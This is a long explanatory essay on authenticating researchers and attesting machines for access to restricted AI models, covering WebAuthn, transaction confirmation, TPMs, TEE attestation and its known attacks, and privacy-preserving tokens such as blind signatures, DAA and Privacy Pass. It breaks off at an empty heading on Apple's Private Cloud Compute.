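They had not finished building the system when they published the paper. The verification server and certificate-handling software existed, but the timing tests used pads prepared in advance. The smart cards they planned to use lacked the extra processor that makes public-key signatures fast.

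### A separate challenge provider

A validation party can also issue the one-time value before the card signs anything. Kilian-Kehr, Haller and colleagues (2010), in *Client authentication using a challenge provider*, describe this arrangement in a patent that the software company SAP applied for in 2004. The *challenge provider* issues the value, and a separate authentication service checks the answer:

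1. The user identifies herself to the challenge provider, for example with a password. It returns a challenge, which can include a random number, the time and the challenge provider's own name, together with its signature on the challenge.
2. Her smart card signs the same challenge.
3. Her computer sends the challenge and both signatures to the authentication service.
4. The authentication service looks up the two public keys and checks both signatures. It can also reject a challenge that is too old.
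5. The application gives her computer a session ticket, which it uses for further requests.

(The patent also allows encryption or hashing instead of signatures.)

An attacker who steals the card still has to get past the challenge provider, and breaking into the provider doesn't let an attacker answer in the card's place. But this protection depends on the two checks being run by independent parties. If the challenge provider colluded with a workstation, it could issue challenges dated next week, and the workstation could collect signatures for later use, as was possible with the clockless cards of 1990.

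In the patent's detailed example, the authentication service is part of the gateway between the user and the application. This makes sense for a company that runs its own gateway, but if the researcher's reseller is dishonest, it could skip both checks and tell the model provider that she had logged in. To prevent this, the model provider would have to verify the signatures itself.

Unlike the card in the 1999 protocol, this one signs a challenge that contains nothing about the order. A successful login shows that the researcher used her card recently. The workstation then holds the session ticket and can use it to order 80 processors as easily as 8.

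### A trusted handheld device

Another way to protect the order is to keep the untrusted machine from handling the user's input at all. In *Securing a Remote Terminal Application with a Mobile Trusted Device* (2004), Oprea, Balfanz and colleagues designed a system for people reaching their home computer from a public terminal. They had in mind a man in New York who, between 2000 and 2002, used keystroke-recording software on terminals in thirteen copy shops to collect more than 450 online banking passwords.

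In their system the user plugs her own handheld computer into the terminal and uses it as a mouse and keyboard, while her home computer's desktop appears on the terminal's screen. The home computer has two encrypted connections. One carries all clicks and keystrokes from the handheld, and the terminal can't read or change them even though the data may pass through it. The other carries the screen image to the terminal. The home computer discards any clicks or keystrokes of the terminal's own.

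The terminal also needs a new key for each time interval, which Oprea and colleagues suggest should be about a minute long. The handheld and the home computer both compute this key as Kᵢ = H(m, i), where m is a secret they agreed on at the start and i is the interval's number. The home computer encrypts the screen image with Kᵢ, and the handheld gives Kᵢ to the terminal. When the user unplugs the handheld and leaves, the terminal receives no more keys and soon can't decrypt new screen images.

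To measure how much network traffic the system added, they used it to open an email program, write a message and send it. This produced 428 KB of traffic. They estimated that an ordinary encrypted remote desktop would have needed at least 382 KB, so the system added at most 12.1%. They did not measure delays, which would depend on the handheld and its connection.

With this system, the researcher could enter her order for 8 processors on the handheld, and the terminal could not change it. She would need neither a pad nor a verification server. But she would rely on one device, with no separate party to notice if somebody tampered with it.

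The terminal can still alter what she sees on the screen. For example, it could move or relabel a button so that she clicks on something she didn't intend to open. Oprea and colleagues tried showing the area around the mouse pointer on the handheld as well, but it was too slow. They considered the attack mostly theoretical because it would require sophisticated software to interpret the screen and alter it convincingly. Software for reading screens is now widely available, which weakens that argument.

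Typing on the handheld was awkward, so they suggested a compromise that they had not yet implemented. The user would type ordinary text on the terminal's keyboard but use the handheld for mouse clicks and command keys. This would bring back the original problem, because the terminal could enter 80, show the user an 8 on the screen and wait for her to click "send".

### Security keys and passkeys

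The security keys and passkeys that people use on websites follow Web Authentication (WebAuthn), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The first version dates from March 2019, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (2026). The current version is Level 3, set out in W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), dated 25 August 2026.

The standard calls the device or software that holds the user's keys an *authenticator*. It can be a USB security key, a phone or part of a laptop. A *passkey* is a credential that the authenticator can find from the website's name alone, so the user doesn't have to enter a username.

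When the user registers with a website, the authenticator makes a new pair of keys for that site and sends it the public key. Two sites therefore can't use these keys to link their records about her. Each site still recognises her whenever she returns, which single-use anonymous tokens are designed to avoid. A later login works like this:

1. The website's server sends a random challenge, 32 bytes long in W3C's sample code.
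2. The browser writes a short record d, which contains the challenge and the address of the site it is connected to, such as https://example.org. It gives the authenticator the site's name and the hash H(d).
3. The authenticator looks for a key that belongs to this site and asks the user to approve the login. A touch may be enough, or the site can require a PIN or fingerprint.
4. The authenticator returns the signature s = Sign(sk, (a, H(d))). Here a is data from the authenticator itself, including a hash of the site's name and a note of whether it verified the user with a PIN or fingerprint.
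5. The server checks the signature, the challenge and the address, then logs her in.

The site's name blocks the relay attack in which a gateway forwards a real challenge to the researcher. If the gateway shows her a copy of the provider's login page while she is on her own laptop, the browser passes the gateway's address to the authenticator. The authenticator finds no key for that address, so the gateway gets no signature that the provider would accept.

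This protection requires an uncompromised browser, because the browser and the authenticator enforce it together. On a borrowed workstation, malicious software could start its own session with the provider and receive a challenge. It could then send the security key the provider's name and the hash of a record it had written, while showing the researcher a login page for her email. If she touched the key, the attacker would be logged in to the provider as her.

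A security key without a display thus has the same weakness as the smart card of 1999. It signs a hash that it can't interpret, and W3C leaves it to the user's computer to show any prompts that the key can't. A phone is somewhat better because it has its own display. In W3C's example, an authenticator with a display tells the user which site is asking for the login, but not what the workstation will do there.

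### Attestation of the key's model

A provider may also want to know what kind of authenticator a customer has. W3C's definition of an authenticator includes software on an ordinary computer and keys stored on a remote server. Users can copy some passkeys to their other devices. The signed data includes a flag that shows whether a passkey can be copied, but a dishonest authenticator could set it wrongly.

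*Attestation* can provide better evidence. At registration, the authenticator signs the new public key with a separate attestation key, which a certificate links to the manufacturer. In what W3C calls basic attestation, all authenticators of a model or production batch often share an attestation key, so the website can recognise the model without singling out one customer's device. The website then decides which models to accept. A programme such as OpenAI's, which requires physical devices for its cyber customers, could use this to reject software passkeys.

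The provider has to trust the manufacturer. If an attestation key leaked, a program could pose as a hardware device of that model. Many registrations give the provider less evidence about the device, because attestation is optional. An authenticator can instead sign its new public key with the matching private key (*self-attestation*), which gives the provider no evidence of where the device came from.

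A genuine attestation covers only the authenticator, not the workstation it is plugged into, which may be compromised. It also does not show who is holding the authenticator. If several people share one, the standard treats them as the same user.

### After the login

Once the server has accepted the signature, W3C expects it to proceed as it would after any other login, such as by setting a cookie. This is a short piece of data that the browser sends with later requests so that the user doesn't have to log in each time. The security key is not involved in those requests. A compromised workstation can use the cookie to order 80 processors, change the account's contact details or create a new API key, and the requests will appear to the provider to come from an approved customer who has just logged in.

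Oprea and colleagues made the same point about one-time passwords. A provider can shorten its sessions and ask for another touch before an important action, but the workstation can misuse that touch too.

A better defence is to have the user confirm the transaction itself on something that the workstation doesn't control. Fraser (2005), in *Method and system for securely displaying and confirming request to perform operation*, describes this in a patent he applied for in 2000. The user has a smart card and a card reader with its own display and buttons. If the workstation sent an order for 80 processors in the researcher's name, the following would happen:

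1. The server creates a challenge that contains the order, a nonce and a question asking whether she made it. It encrypts the challenge with her public key.
2. The workstation passes the encrypted challenge to the card reader. The reader decrypts it with the help of the card and displays the order for 80 processors.
3. The researcher presses "no". The reader encrypts her answer and the nonce with the server's public key and sends them back.
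4. The server decrypts the answer and refuses the order.

The workstation can't replace her answer with a "yes", because a forged "yes" would have to include the nonce, which only her card can decrypt. The workstation could block her answer, but then the server would never receive the approval it needs. No separate validation party is involved, so the host has nobody to collude with except the provider. The user must still trust the maker of the card reader.

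Fraser explains why the display is necessary by citing an earlier system in which the user only pressed a "yes" key to show she was present. An intruder could show her a small payment on the computer's screen and use her approval for a much larger one.

A website can partly confirm an order with WebAuthn by computing the challenge from the order and a random number, n = H(r, order). Like any signed request, this protects a user only if her own computer shows her the order accurately. If her workstation is compromised, the provider would just have stronger evidence of an order she didn't intend. self-issued (2026), a blog by a contributor to the standard, mentions an extension for "raw signing" as a next step. If this lets websites ask for signatures on the orders themselves, users will still need a trustworthy display to know what they are signing.

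Confirmation also takes time and attention, even without the arithmetic required in 1999. The researcher can reasonably check an order for processors or a change to her account, but not the thousands of model requests that her software sends overnight. If a device asks her to confirm them all, she will probably start pressing "yes" without reading. For work that runs without her, the provider needs some evidence about the machine doing it.

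## Attested machines and their limits, 2003 to 2026

If the researcher leaves her software running on a rented server overnight, the server's owner could replace it with another program. Remote attestation lets a distant party check for this.

### The trusted platform module

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body formed in 2003, maintains the standard for the *trusted platform module* (TPM), a security chip found in many computers. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip records a start-up. A small piece of firmware runs first and computes the hash of the next piece of software before handing control to it. That software does the same for the next piece, and so on up to the operating system.

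The TPM keeps the results in registers that software can add to but not overwrite. To add a measurement m to a register r, the TPM replaces r with H(r, m). If the firmware, boot loader and operating system have the hashes m₁, m₂ and m₃, the register ends up as H(H(H(0, m₁), m₂), m₃). A tampered boot loader can't remove its own hash, because the firmware recorded it before the boot loader ran.

Each TPM has a unique key from its manufacturer. To limit this key's exposure, the TPM derives separate attestation keys and uses them to sign the registers. The researcher can then compare the signed values with those she expects from an untampered boot.

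A TPM does not encrypt the server's memory, so whoever controls the operating system can read a user's data while her program runs. On a cloud server, she usually gets a virtual TPM, which is software that imitates the chip for one virtual machine. The virtual TPM may no longer be reliable if an attacker takes over the hypervisor, the software that runs all the virtual machines on the server.

### TEEs for programs, virtual machines and AI chips

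A TEE measures and protects software. Intel's SGX, introduced in 2015, protects a single program inside an *enclave*, an area of memory that the processor encrypts and that even the operating system can't read. Ménétrey and colleagues put the memory available to enclaves at 128 MB on consumer processors and 512 GB on the server processors of 2021. Developers often had to change programs to run them in an enclave, but a small enclave contains little code that could go wrong.

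AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. The researcher could move her existing software into one with almost no changes. She would then also have to trust the operating system, which is far larger than a typical enclave program.

Large AI models run mostly on accelerators such as NVIDIA's H100, which have their own processors and memory. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes how the protection extends to them. The essay comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and gives the author's own views. The H100 has its own identity and attestation keys. A program in the protected virtual machine collects the accelerator's report at start-up, and the virtual machine can send that report along with its own. The main processor and the accelerator encrypt the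 data they exchange. The largest models need many accelerators, all of which have to be inside the protected area, and support for this is less mature than support for ordinary processors.

### What each part of the evidence prevents

The evidence from a TEE has roughly this form:

E = Sign(sk, (M, H(n, k)))

Here sk is a private key that belongs to the hardware, and M is the measurement of the software. The verifier, which is the validation party for machines, supplies the nonce n. The program inside the TEE generates a key pair for the session and contributes the public key, k. The hash saves space because Intel TDX leaves the program only 64 bytes for data of its choice, and a SHA-256 hash takes 32.

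| Part of the evidence | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Signature with sk | An ordinary computer posing as a TEE |
| Measurement M | A genuine TEE running a different program |
| Nonce n | Replay of a report from an earlier session |
| Session key k | Another machine presenting the report as its own and reading the traffic |

The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the hardware's key to the chip maker and checks the signature. It looks up M in a list of approved programs and recomputes H(n, k). If everything matches, it uses k to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.

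The chip maker is at the top of the chain. On a TDX server, an enclave supplied by Intel generates the attestation key. Another Intel enclave signs it with a key derived from that particular processor, and Intel certifies the processor's key. Verifiers used to send each report to an Intel service for checking. A newer system lets them run their own, but they still rely on Intel's certificates. If the chip maker colluded with the host, it could certify a key that isn't in any chip, and the host could sign whatever measurement it liked. (Intel's older scheme used group signatures, which hide which chip signed, an idea that anonymous credentials apply to people.)

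None of the parts identifies a user, although the software can check users itself. Suppose the gateway's program accepts a request only if an approved researcher has signed it. The provider can then tell from M that this rule is in force. But if the program gets its list of approved researchers from the reseller, the evidence does not show that the reseller checked anybody's passport. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about data from the web, noting that a trusted computer can prove that a program fetched a weather report from a certain site, but not that the report is correct.

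### SafeKeeper's enclave and its unknown visitors

Krawiecka, Kurnikov and colleagues (2017), in *SafeKeeper*, used an enclave to protect passwords from the website that receives them. They cite an estimate that 43 to 51% of users reuse passwords. If the researcher had the same password for the reseller's website and for her account with the provider, a dishonest reseller could try it there. SafeKeeper is meant to keep the password secret even from someone who runs the web server. A login works as follows:

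1. Before anyone connects, the enclave makes a pair of keys and obtains evidence that includes the hash of the public one. The website sends this evidence with its login page.
2. An add-on in the user's browser has Intel's service check the evidence, and compares the measurement with a short list of genuine SafeKeeper enclaves.
3. The user types her password. The add-on encrypts it so that only the enclave can read it.
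4. The enclave decrypts the password and computes MAC(K, (password, salt)). The salt is a random number that belongs to the account, and K is a secret that never leaves the protection of the enclave.
5. The website compares the result with the value in its database and decides whether to let the user in.

A thief who steals the database can't test guesses without K. The website's operator could submit guesses to the enclave, which allows only 144 attempts per account per day. Krawiecka and colleagues assume that an average password has about a million equally likely values, so guessing it would take some 524,000 attempts, or about ten years at that rate. The operator could still guess very common passwords quickly.

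Krawiecka and colleagues leave a nonce out of the evidence because SGX doesn't allow the enclave's code to change once it starts running, so an old report still leads to a key that only the genuine enclave holds. The website can therefore prepare one report for all its visitors.

The enclave proves itself to the browser but gets no proof of who the user is, and the SafeKeeper paper states that anyone, including an adversary, can connect. The server decides who the user is, and the enclave doesn't learn whether a login succeeded. The reseller could therefore let a stranger into the researcher's account on its own website without her password. SafeKeeper does protect the password itself, which she might also use elsewhere.

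SafeKeeper was fast in tests. A common password library handled 446 passwords a second with its default settings and 1,653 with SafeKeeper. The library's default method hashes each password 256 times, while SafeKeeper makes a single calculation, so the gain doesn't show that enclaves speed up the work. Checking the evidence took 866 milliseconds, or 296 if the browser was already connected to the checking service, and the add-on can do this while the page loads. The enclave needed at most 110 MB of memory for a million accounts.

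The user has to notice whether SafeKeeper's protection is on. In a study, 64 people read instructions and then looked at 25 copies of popular websites, some of which imitated SafeKeeper's highlighting. They judged correctly in 87% of cases whether the site protected their password. A separate group of 22 people without instructions were right in 74% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

SafeKeeper also depends on the user's browser and operating system being trustworthy. On a borrowed workstation, malicious software could record the password before the add-on encrypted it. Scripts on the web page could do the same, so careful users have to turn them off.

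### Evidence from another machine

A dishonest server can relay the verifier's challenge to a genuine machine and return that machine's report. Researchers call this a *cuckoo attack* when the genuine machine answers with its TPM (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, *SinClave*, 2023).

The session key keeps the dishonest server from reading the traffic, but the verifier still doesn't know where the genuine machine is. If the reseller has promised to run the researcher's work in a large cloud provider's data centre, it could instead run the work in its own warehouse, on a genuine processor with the right software, and the evidence would look the same. Rezabek and colleagues also describe mix-and-match attacks, in which an operator combines valid reports from several machines to make them look like one trustworthy machine.

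Timing the answers is one possible defence, since a relayed reply takes longer. According to Gregor and colleagues, such methods raise many false alarms and need special conditions, such as turning off some operating system processes during the measurement.

### A trusted enclave with the wrong instructions

Gregor and colleagues also found a way to defeat the session key. The measurement covers only what is in the enclave when it starts. Many programs load further code or settings afterwards, which can change their behaviour completely. If the researcher's program is written in Python, for example, the enclave may start with only the Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs. An enclave that later loads an attacker's script has the same M as one that loads hers.

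An attacker can reuse an enclave that the verifier trusts if the enclave follows the attacker's instructions and puts a session key the attacker chose in its attestation report. The hardware is genuine and the measurement is correct, so the verifier accepts the report and sends her secrets, such as the keys to her encrypted files, to the attacker. A nonce doesn't prevent this because the report is new.

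The researchers demonstrated this on SCONE and SGX-LKL, two systems for running ordinary software in SGX enclaves. They warn that AMD SEV and Intel TDX have a similar weakness because both also stop measuring after startup. Gloria Z writes that a security firm's audit of WhatsApp's private AI service heavily emphasized such incomplete measurements. SafeKeeper's enclave is a less promising target because it has only 248 lines of its own code and does one job.

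The researcher could put all her code and settings into the enclave before it starts, but this would be awkward for large programs, and secrets can't go in at that point because the host could read them. SinClave, the defence that Gregor and colleagues built, instead makes every enclave recognisably different:

1. Before the enclave starts, the host asks the verifier for a token, which the verifier makes for this one enclave.
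2. The host adds a page of memory to the enclave. It contains the token t and the verifier's identity V.
3. The processor includes this page in the measurement, which becomes M = H(software, t, V). The verifier knows all three parts, so it can calculate the right value in advance. It also signs a permit for an enclave with exactly this measurement.
4. As soon as the enclave starts, it contacts V and accepts its settings from nobody else.
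5. The verifier checks the evidence, sends the settings and secrets, and refuses the token from then on.

If the attacker replaces V with their own identity, M changes and the verifier rejects the enclave. If they leave V in place, the enclave won't accept their instructions. The token is a one-time value, like the nonce, but it goes into the enclave before the enclave starts, so an attacker can't add it to one they already control.

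The verifier doesn't have to hash the whole program again for each token. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, so SinClave saves the hash state just before the extra page and continues from there, which takes 32 microseconds.

Fetching the extra page added 26.3 milliseconds to each start. In longer tests, the overhead was 1.03% for a simple Python program, 2.49% for image recognition and 13.2% for training a small neural network. Gregor and colleagues call this negligible, which seems fair for the first two tests but generous for the training test.

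The researcher has to trust the verifier completely, because it holds the signing key and her secrets. If it colluded with the host, it could issue the attacker a valid token or hand over the secrets. SinClave also can't detect an attacker who exploits a bug in her program after the program has received its settings.

### The physical attacks of 2025

All of these checks depend on the host not having the hardware's private key. In September and October 2025, researchers published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, in which they extracted such keys from servers they could open. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* summarises both attacks. Its author works at Ritual, a company that builds a blockchain on TEEs and therefore has the same problem.

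WireTap worked on Intel SGX servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000, and the researchers needed less than an hour to obtain a key for signing SGX evidence. They used forged evidence to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and received the secret seed that its trusted machines share.

TEE.fail extended the attack to Intel TDX and the newer DDR5 memory, at about the same cost. The researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

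A host with such a key can write any M and k into the evidence and sign it together with the verifier's fresh nonce. SinClave's token doesn't prevent this, because the host can calculate the measurement the verifier expects and sign it without starting an enclave.

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside their threat models. Intel did not assign the flaw an official vulnerability number, AMD planned no firmware updates, and according to the essay, Intel can't repair its memory encryption through an update. Their reply is consistent with what they had promised, since they designed their TEEs for cloud servers in guarded buildings. SafeKeeper makes the same assumption and excludes physical attacks. But a verifier sees only the evidence, which looks the same whether the machine is in a guarded building or a garage.

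According to the essay, every affected blockchain network that published a response either already had controls besides attestation on who could run a machine or added them afterwards.

### Tying the evidence to a data centre

Rezabek and colleagues propose adding proof of the machine's location. Their system, Data Center Execution Assurance, requires two signed reports. One is the usual report on the protected virtual machine, signed with Intel's key. The other is signed by the server's TPM, whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. Both contain measurements of the machine's start-up, including the firmware settings and the operating system. The verifier compares these measurements to check that both reports describe the same start-up.

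A host in a garage can't produce the second report, because the cloud provider has not certified its TPM. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google's servers and proved in a formal model that the system resists relay attacks even if the host's software is malicious. If an attacker breaks the link to the TPM, TDX still gives the researcher its ordinary protection.

This protection requires trust in the cloud provider. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. This is plausible for a large company with many customers, but less so for a small hosting firm owned by a friend of the reseller. A provider that colluded with the reseller could certify a TPM in the reseller's warehouse.

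The prototype also depends on features that some processors lack. AMD's SEV-SNP measures a virtual machine when it starts but has no registers for measuring software that loads later. Rezabek and colleagues knew of no commercial processors with Arm's equivalent of TDX.

Some cloud providers already vouch for their machines in other ways. The Ritual essay compares them as they stood when the author wrote it:

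| Provider | What the evidence shows about location | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nitro) | Amazon signs the whole report | No memory encryption, so the user relies on Amazon alone |
| Microsoft Azure | Microsoft certifies the virtual TPM | The hardware's measurement covers Microsoft's software layer, and outsiders can't match that layer to its published source code |
| Google Cloud, ordinary protected virtual machines | Nothing | Anyone can run the published firmware elsewhere and get similar evidence |
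| OVH and OpenMetal | Nothing | Evidence from their servers looks the same as evidence from an attacker's garage |

Intel has designed a standard way for any hosting company to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools for it were not yet available. The method would give customers more choice, but every additional company able to sign such statements would also have to be honest.

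The Proof of Cloud alliance, which is separate from the paper of that title, sends witnesses to confirm that a processor is where its operator claims, so the check doesn't depend on the operator's own signature. But witnesses have to check each processor individually, and a visit shows only where the processor was that day. The alliance's public register was also not yet searchable.

An honest provider can still have a dishonest employee. The essay's author also worries about governments, noting that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and bar the recipient from disclosing the demand. The author suggests that one could force a chip maker to hand over signing keys, but calls this speculative. A demand for records is also quite different from an order to tamper with a server.

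Using several providers helps with some of these risks and worsens others. If the researcher runs the same calculation with three providers and one gets a different answer, she knows something is wrong. But if all three hold her secret, any one of them can leak it.

### Chips that outsiders can't inspect

Gloria Z considers *hardware auditability* the biggest problem with using TEEs to check on AI. An outsider can read a program's source code, rebuild it and compare the hash with M, but has no comparable way to check the chip that reports M. Customers can't see how the maker designed and manufactured the chip, or who had access to its keys. Gregor and colleagues note that for SGX, Intel generates one of the processor's secrets and keeps a copy.

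An inspector could visit the factory, but then everyone else would have to trust the inspector. The essay's preferred answer is open chip designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, that anyone can examine. These would help with errors and back doors in the design, but would not show that the factory followed the design or that nobody copied a key during manufacture. Gloria Z counts the origin of the keys among the problems without a settled solution.

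Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reach a similar diagnosis. Their working paper for the research organisation RAND, which has not been peer reviewed, proposes six layers of verification, one of them based on security features inside AI chips. It lists six obstacles to trusting those features:

| Problem | Evidence or consequence |
|---|---|
| Mixed track record | A graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's TPM in 2020 despite its high security certification. iPhones, by contrast, have become much harder to break into. |
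| Poor security practices | Leading AI chips lack a separate area used only for security, and makers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. |
| Conflict with performance | Better protection can slow a chip down or delay its release. |
| Untrusted supply chain | The verifier may not trust the company that designed or made the chip. |
| Untrusted surroundings | The other side may control the building and the network. |
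| Difficulty of repair | Makers usually can't fix flaws in finished hardware. Replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. |

Baker and colleagues think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. Gloria Z is more hopeful and expects commercial demand for private AI services to fund many of the fixes. Both are writing about agreements between rival states, where the other side may have an intelligence service and influence over a chip maker. A reseller has neither, so the supply chain matters less in the researcher's case. The machine's physical surroundings matter as much as they do between states, because any reseller can afford a $1,000 attack.

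Gloria Z describes another problem, one that better chips would not solve. Evidence from a protected virtual machine covers only that machine, and the same server can run a second one with a different model or without any monitoring. Because a TEE isolates each machine from the others, the attested machine can't detect what the second one is doing.

Even a small hidden share of a data centre's chips can matter. In the essay's example, a data centre has 10,000 AI chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator secretly uses 1% of them, it has 10¹⁷ operations a second. After 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, it reaches a total of 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty.

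A model provider has an easier task than a treaty inspector because it can refuse every connection that comes without valid evidence, so a second machine at the reseller can't use the provider's model directly. An inspector who wants to account for a whole data centre has no single connection to control. Gloria Z suggests combining power and network measurements with surprise tests and repeated calculations, but says nobody has a settled design yet.

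## Single-use tokens and proofs that hide who the user is, 2004 to 2026

Even an honest, well-protected gateway needs somebody to tell it who the researcher is. If she answers a challenge from the validation party before every session, that party learns when she works and which providers she uses. It has also seen her passport, so it can record this under her real name. A company that vouched for thousands of people could keep such records on all of them, then sell them, lose them or have to hand them to a court.

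Chaum's *Achieving Electronic Privacy* (1992) raises a similar objection to identity numbers. Organisations that all identify a person by the same number can combine their records into a single dossier. Digital signatures could make this worse, because anyone who obtains a copy of a signed record can check that it is genuine.

Chaum had published a way around this in *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983). One party checks the user's identity and signs a token for her without seeing the token. Another party later accepts the token and can tell that the signature is valid, but not who received it. The two parties can't work out who she is by comparing their records.

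### A blind signature in small numbers

The patent *Blind signature systems* explains the idea with envelopes lined with carbon paper. Alice puts a blank slip of paper in each of two envelopes, and Bob signs the outside of both. When she takes the slips out, each has a carbon copy of his signature. Bob recognises the signatures but can't tell which slip was in which envelope.

The digital version can use RSA, a common signature method in which every result is the remainder after division by a public number n. Suppose n = 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, an exponent only the issuer knows. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the 3rd power, which gives back the original number.

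1. The researcher's laptop picks a random token, 5, and a random blinding factor, 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks that she is an approved researcher and signs the 7. Since 7⁷ leaves 28, it returns 28.
3. The laptop divides by the blinding factor: 28 / 2 = 14. This is the issuer's signature on 5, because 5⁷ also leaves 14.
4. Later, the laptop sends the provider the token 5 and the signature 14. The provider computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the token is valid. It adds 5 to its list of spent tokens and lets her in.

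If a gateway replays the 5 and the 14 a week later, the provider finds 5 on its list of spent tokens and refuses the request. Services that accept the same tokens need to share this list, or a user could spend each token once at every service.

The issuer saw 7 and 28, while the provider saw 5 and 14. Even if the two collude, they can't link the issuer's numbers to the provider's, because a token of 10 with a blinding factor of 16 would also have given the issuer a 7. More computing power would not help, because the issuer's numbers fit other tokens equally well. Chaum calls such tokens "unconditionally untraceable".

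Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and sign a hash of the token. If they signed the token itself, anyone could first pick a signature, such as 2, and then compute 2³ = 8 to get a valid token without asking the issuer.

As with Lamport's one-time passwords, a gateway can steal a user's token in transit and use it for its own request. The provider can't detect the theft because the token contains nothing about the user or her request.

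### Direct anonymous attestation

Security chips such as TPMs have a similar privacy problem. If a TPM signed every report with its built-in key, anyone who compared the reports could tell they came from the same computer. Putting the same key in all TPMs would hide which computer signed a report, but anyone who extracted the key from one chip could imitate any of them.

According to *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007), the industry's first solution was a "Privacy CA", an authority that checked a chip's built-in key and certified a new one for the chip to use. The authority had to take part in every transaction and could identify the chip by sharing its records with the verifier. *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) describes the replacement that the Trusted Computing Group adopted.

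In direct anonymous attestation (DAA), the chip proves that an issuer has certified it without revealing which chip it is. Because the chip is slow, its host, the computer around it, does much of the work. First they obtain a certificate:

1. The chip picks a secret number f and sends the issuer a commitment, which fixes the value of f without revealing it. It uses its built-in key to show that the commitment comes from a genuine chip.
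2. The issuer signs the hidden f, much as in a blind signature.
3. The host stores one part of the signed certificate. The chip keeps f and the other part.

The chip and the host can then prove to any verifier that they have a certificate without showing it. They do this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which reveals nothing except that a statement is true. In a small example from *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026), the prover's secret is 7 and the public value is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23.

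1. The prover picks a random number, 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, 5.
3. The prover computes 3 + 5 × 7 = 38 and sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 5. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.)
4. The verifier checks that 2⁵ and 8 × 13⁵ leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both leave 9.

Someone who doesn't know the secret number, 7, can prepare a valid answer to only one challenge in advance. A recording of the exchange proves nothing to anyone else, because a forger could choose the challenge and answer first, then calculate an opening number that fits them. DAA combines several such proofs and includes the verifier's nonce, so the verifier rejects an old proof.

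The chip also gives the verifier a pseudonym, which it computes by raising the verifier's base number to the power of f. With f = 7, the pseudonym is 13 for a verifier whose base is 2, and 2 for a verifier whose base is 3. Each verifier can recognise the chip when it returns, but with numbers of realistic size, the two verifiers can't tell that they have seen the same chip. A verifier can change its base every day, or let the chip pick a random base each time so that no two visits match.

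The host can always break the user's privacy, since it can attach a serial number to everything the chip sends. But it can't forge a proof without the chip, because it never learns the chip's secret, f. Camenisch adds that privacy returns once the user removes the malicious software.

Someone who extracts the secret f and the rest of the certificate can forge proofs without the chip. The issuer can't identify honest members, but it can create false ones by certifying secrets that aren't in any chip.

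A dishonest chip can threaten privacy too. In *One TPM to Bind Them All*, Camenisch, Chen and colleagues examine a proposed repair to the TPM 2.0 standard that would have added a random number from the chip to each signature. A tampered chip could have hidden an identifier in that number without the host noticing. They designed a different repair, and the Trusted Computing Group adopted some of their changes.

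If a thief publishes a stolen key, verifiers can add it to a blacklist. For example, if the leaked key f is 7 and the base is 2, they compute the pseudonym 13 and refuse it. A thief who keeps the key private avoids this check, although a verifier that uses a fixed base may notice the same pseudonym appearing too often.

*Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007) describes EPID, a scheme that lets a verifier revoke a chip whose key has not been published. The verifier can do this with a suspicious signature from the chip, without knowing its key or identity. The signature goes on a revocation list, and each later signer has to prove that its own secret didn't produce any signature on the list. This takes one proof per signature, so logins become slower as the list grows. Intel has built EPID into its chipsets and processors.

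### Privacy Pass

DAA hides which computer is making a request, while Privacy Pass uses blind tokens to hide which user is making it. Its designers wanted to spare people from repeatedly solving puzzles to show they were not bots. Cloudflare and Apple are among the companies that have implemented it, according to *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025). The IETF published the architecture in *RFC 9576 on The Privacy Pass Architecture* (2024).

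An earlier draft, IETF's *Privacy Pass Architecture* (2023), defines four roles. The *client* is the user's software, and the *origin* is the service that accepts tokens. An *attester* checks something about the client, and an *issuer* signs tokens based on that check. In the running example, the company that saw the researcher's passport would be the attester, and the model provider would be the origin.

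Some tokens use the blind RSA signature shown above, which anyone can check with the issuer's public key. Others can be checked only with the issuer's secret key, k, so they suit a provider that issues its own tokens. *UPPRESSO* (2021) describes how this second kind works. The user multiplies a token T by a random number e and sends the result, [e]T, to the issuer. The issuer multiplies this by k and returns [ke]T, and the user removes e to get [k]T.

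Even if one company fills several of the roles, blinding prevents it from matching a token to the login at which it was issued. But the researcher is hidden only among the people whose tokens look the same. If the provider has approved three people for a restricted model, it knows the user is one of those three. An issuer that colluded with the provider could single her out by signing her tokens with a key it used for nobody else, unless users compared the public keys they received. Timing can also identify her if she spends a token a second after collecting it. The IETF discusses such risks as "partitioning".

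### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

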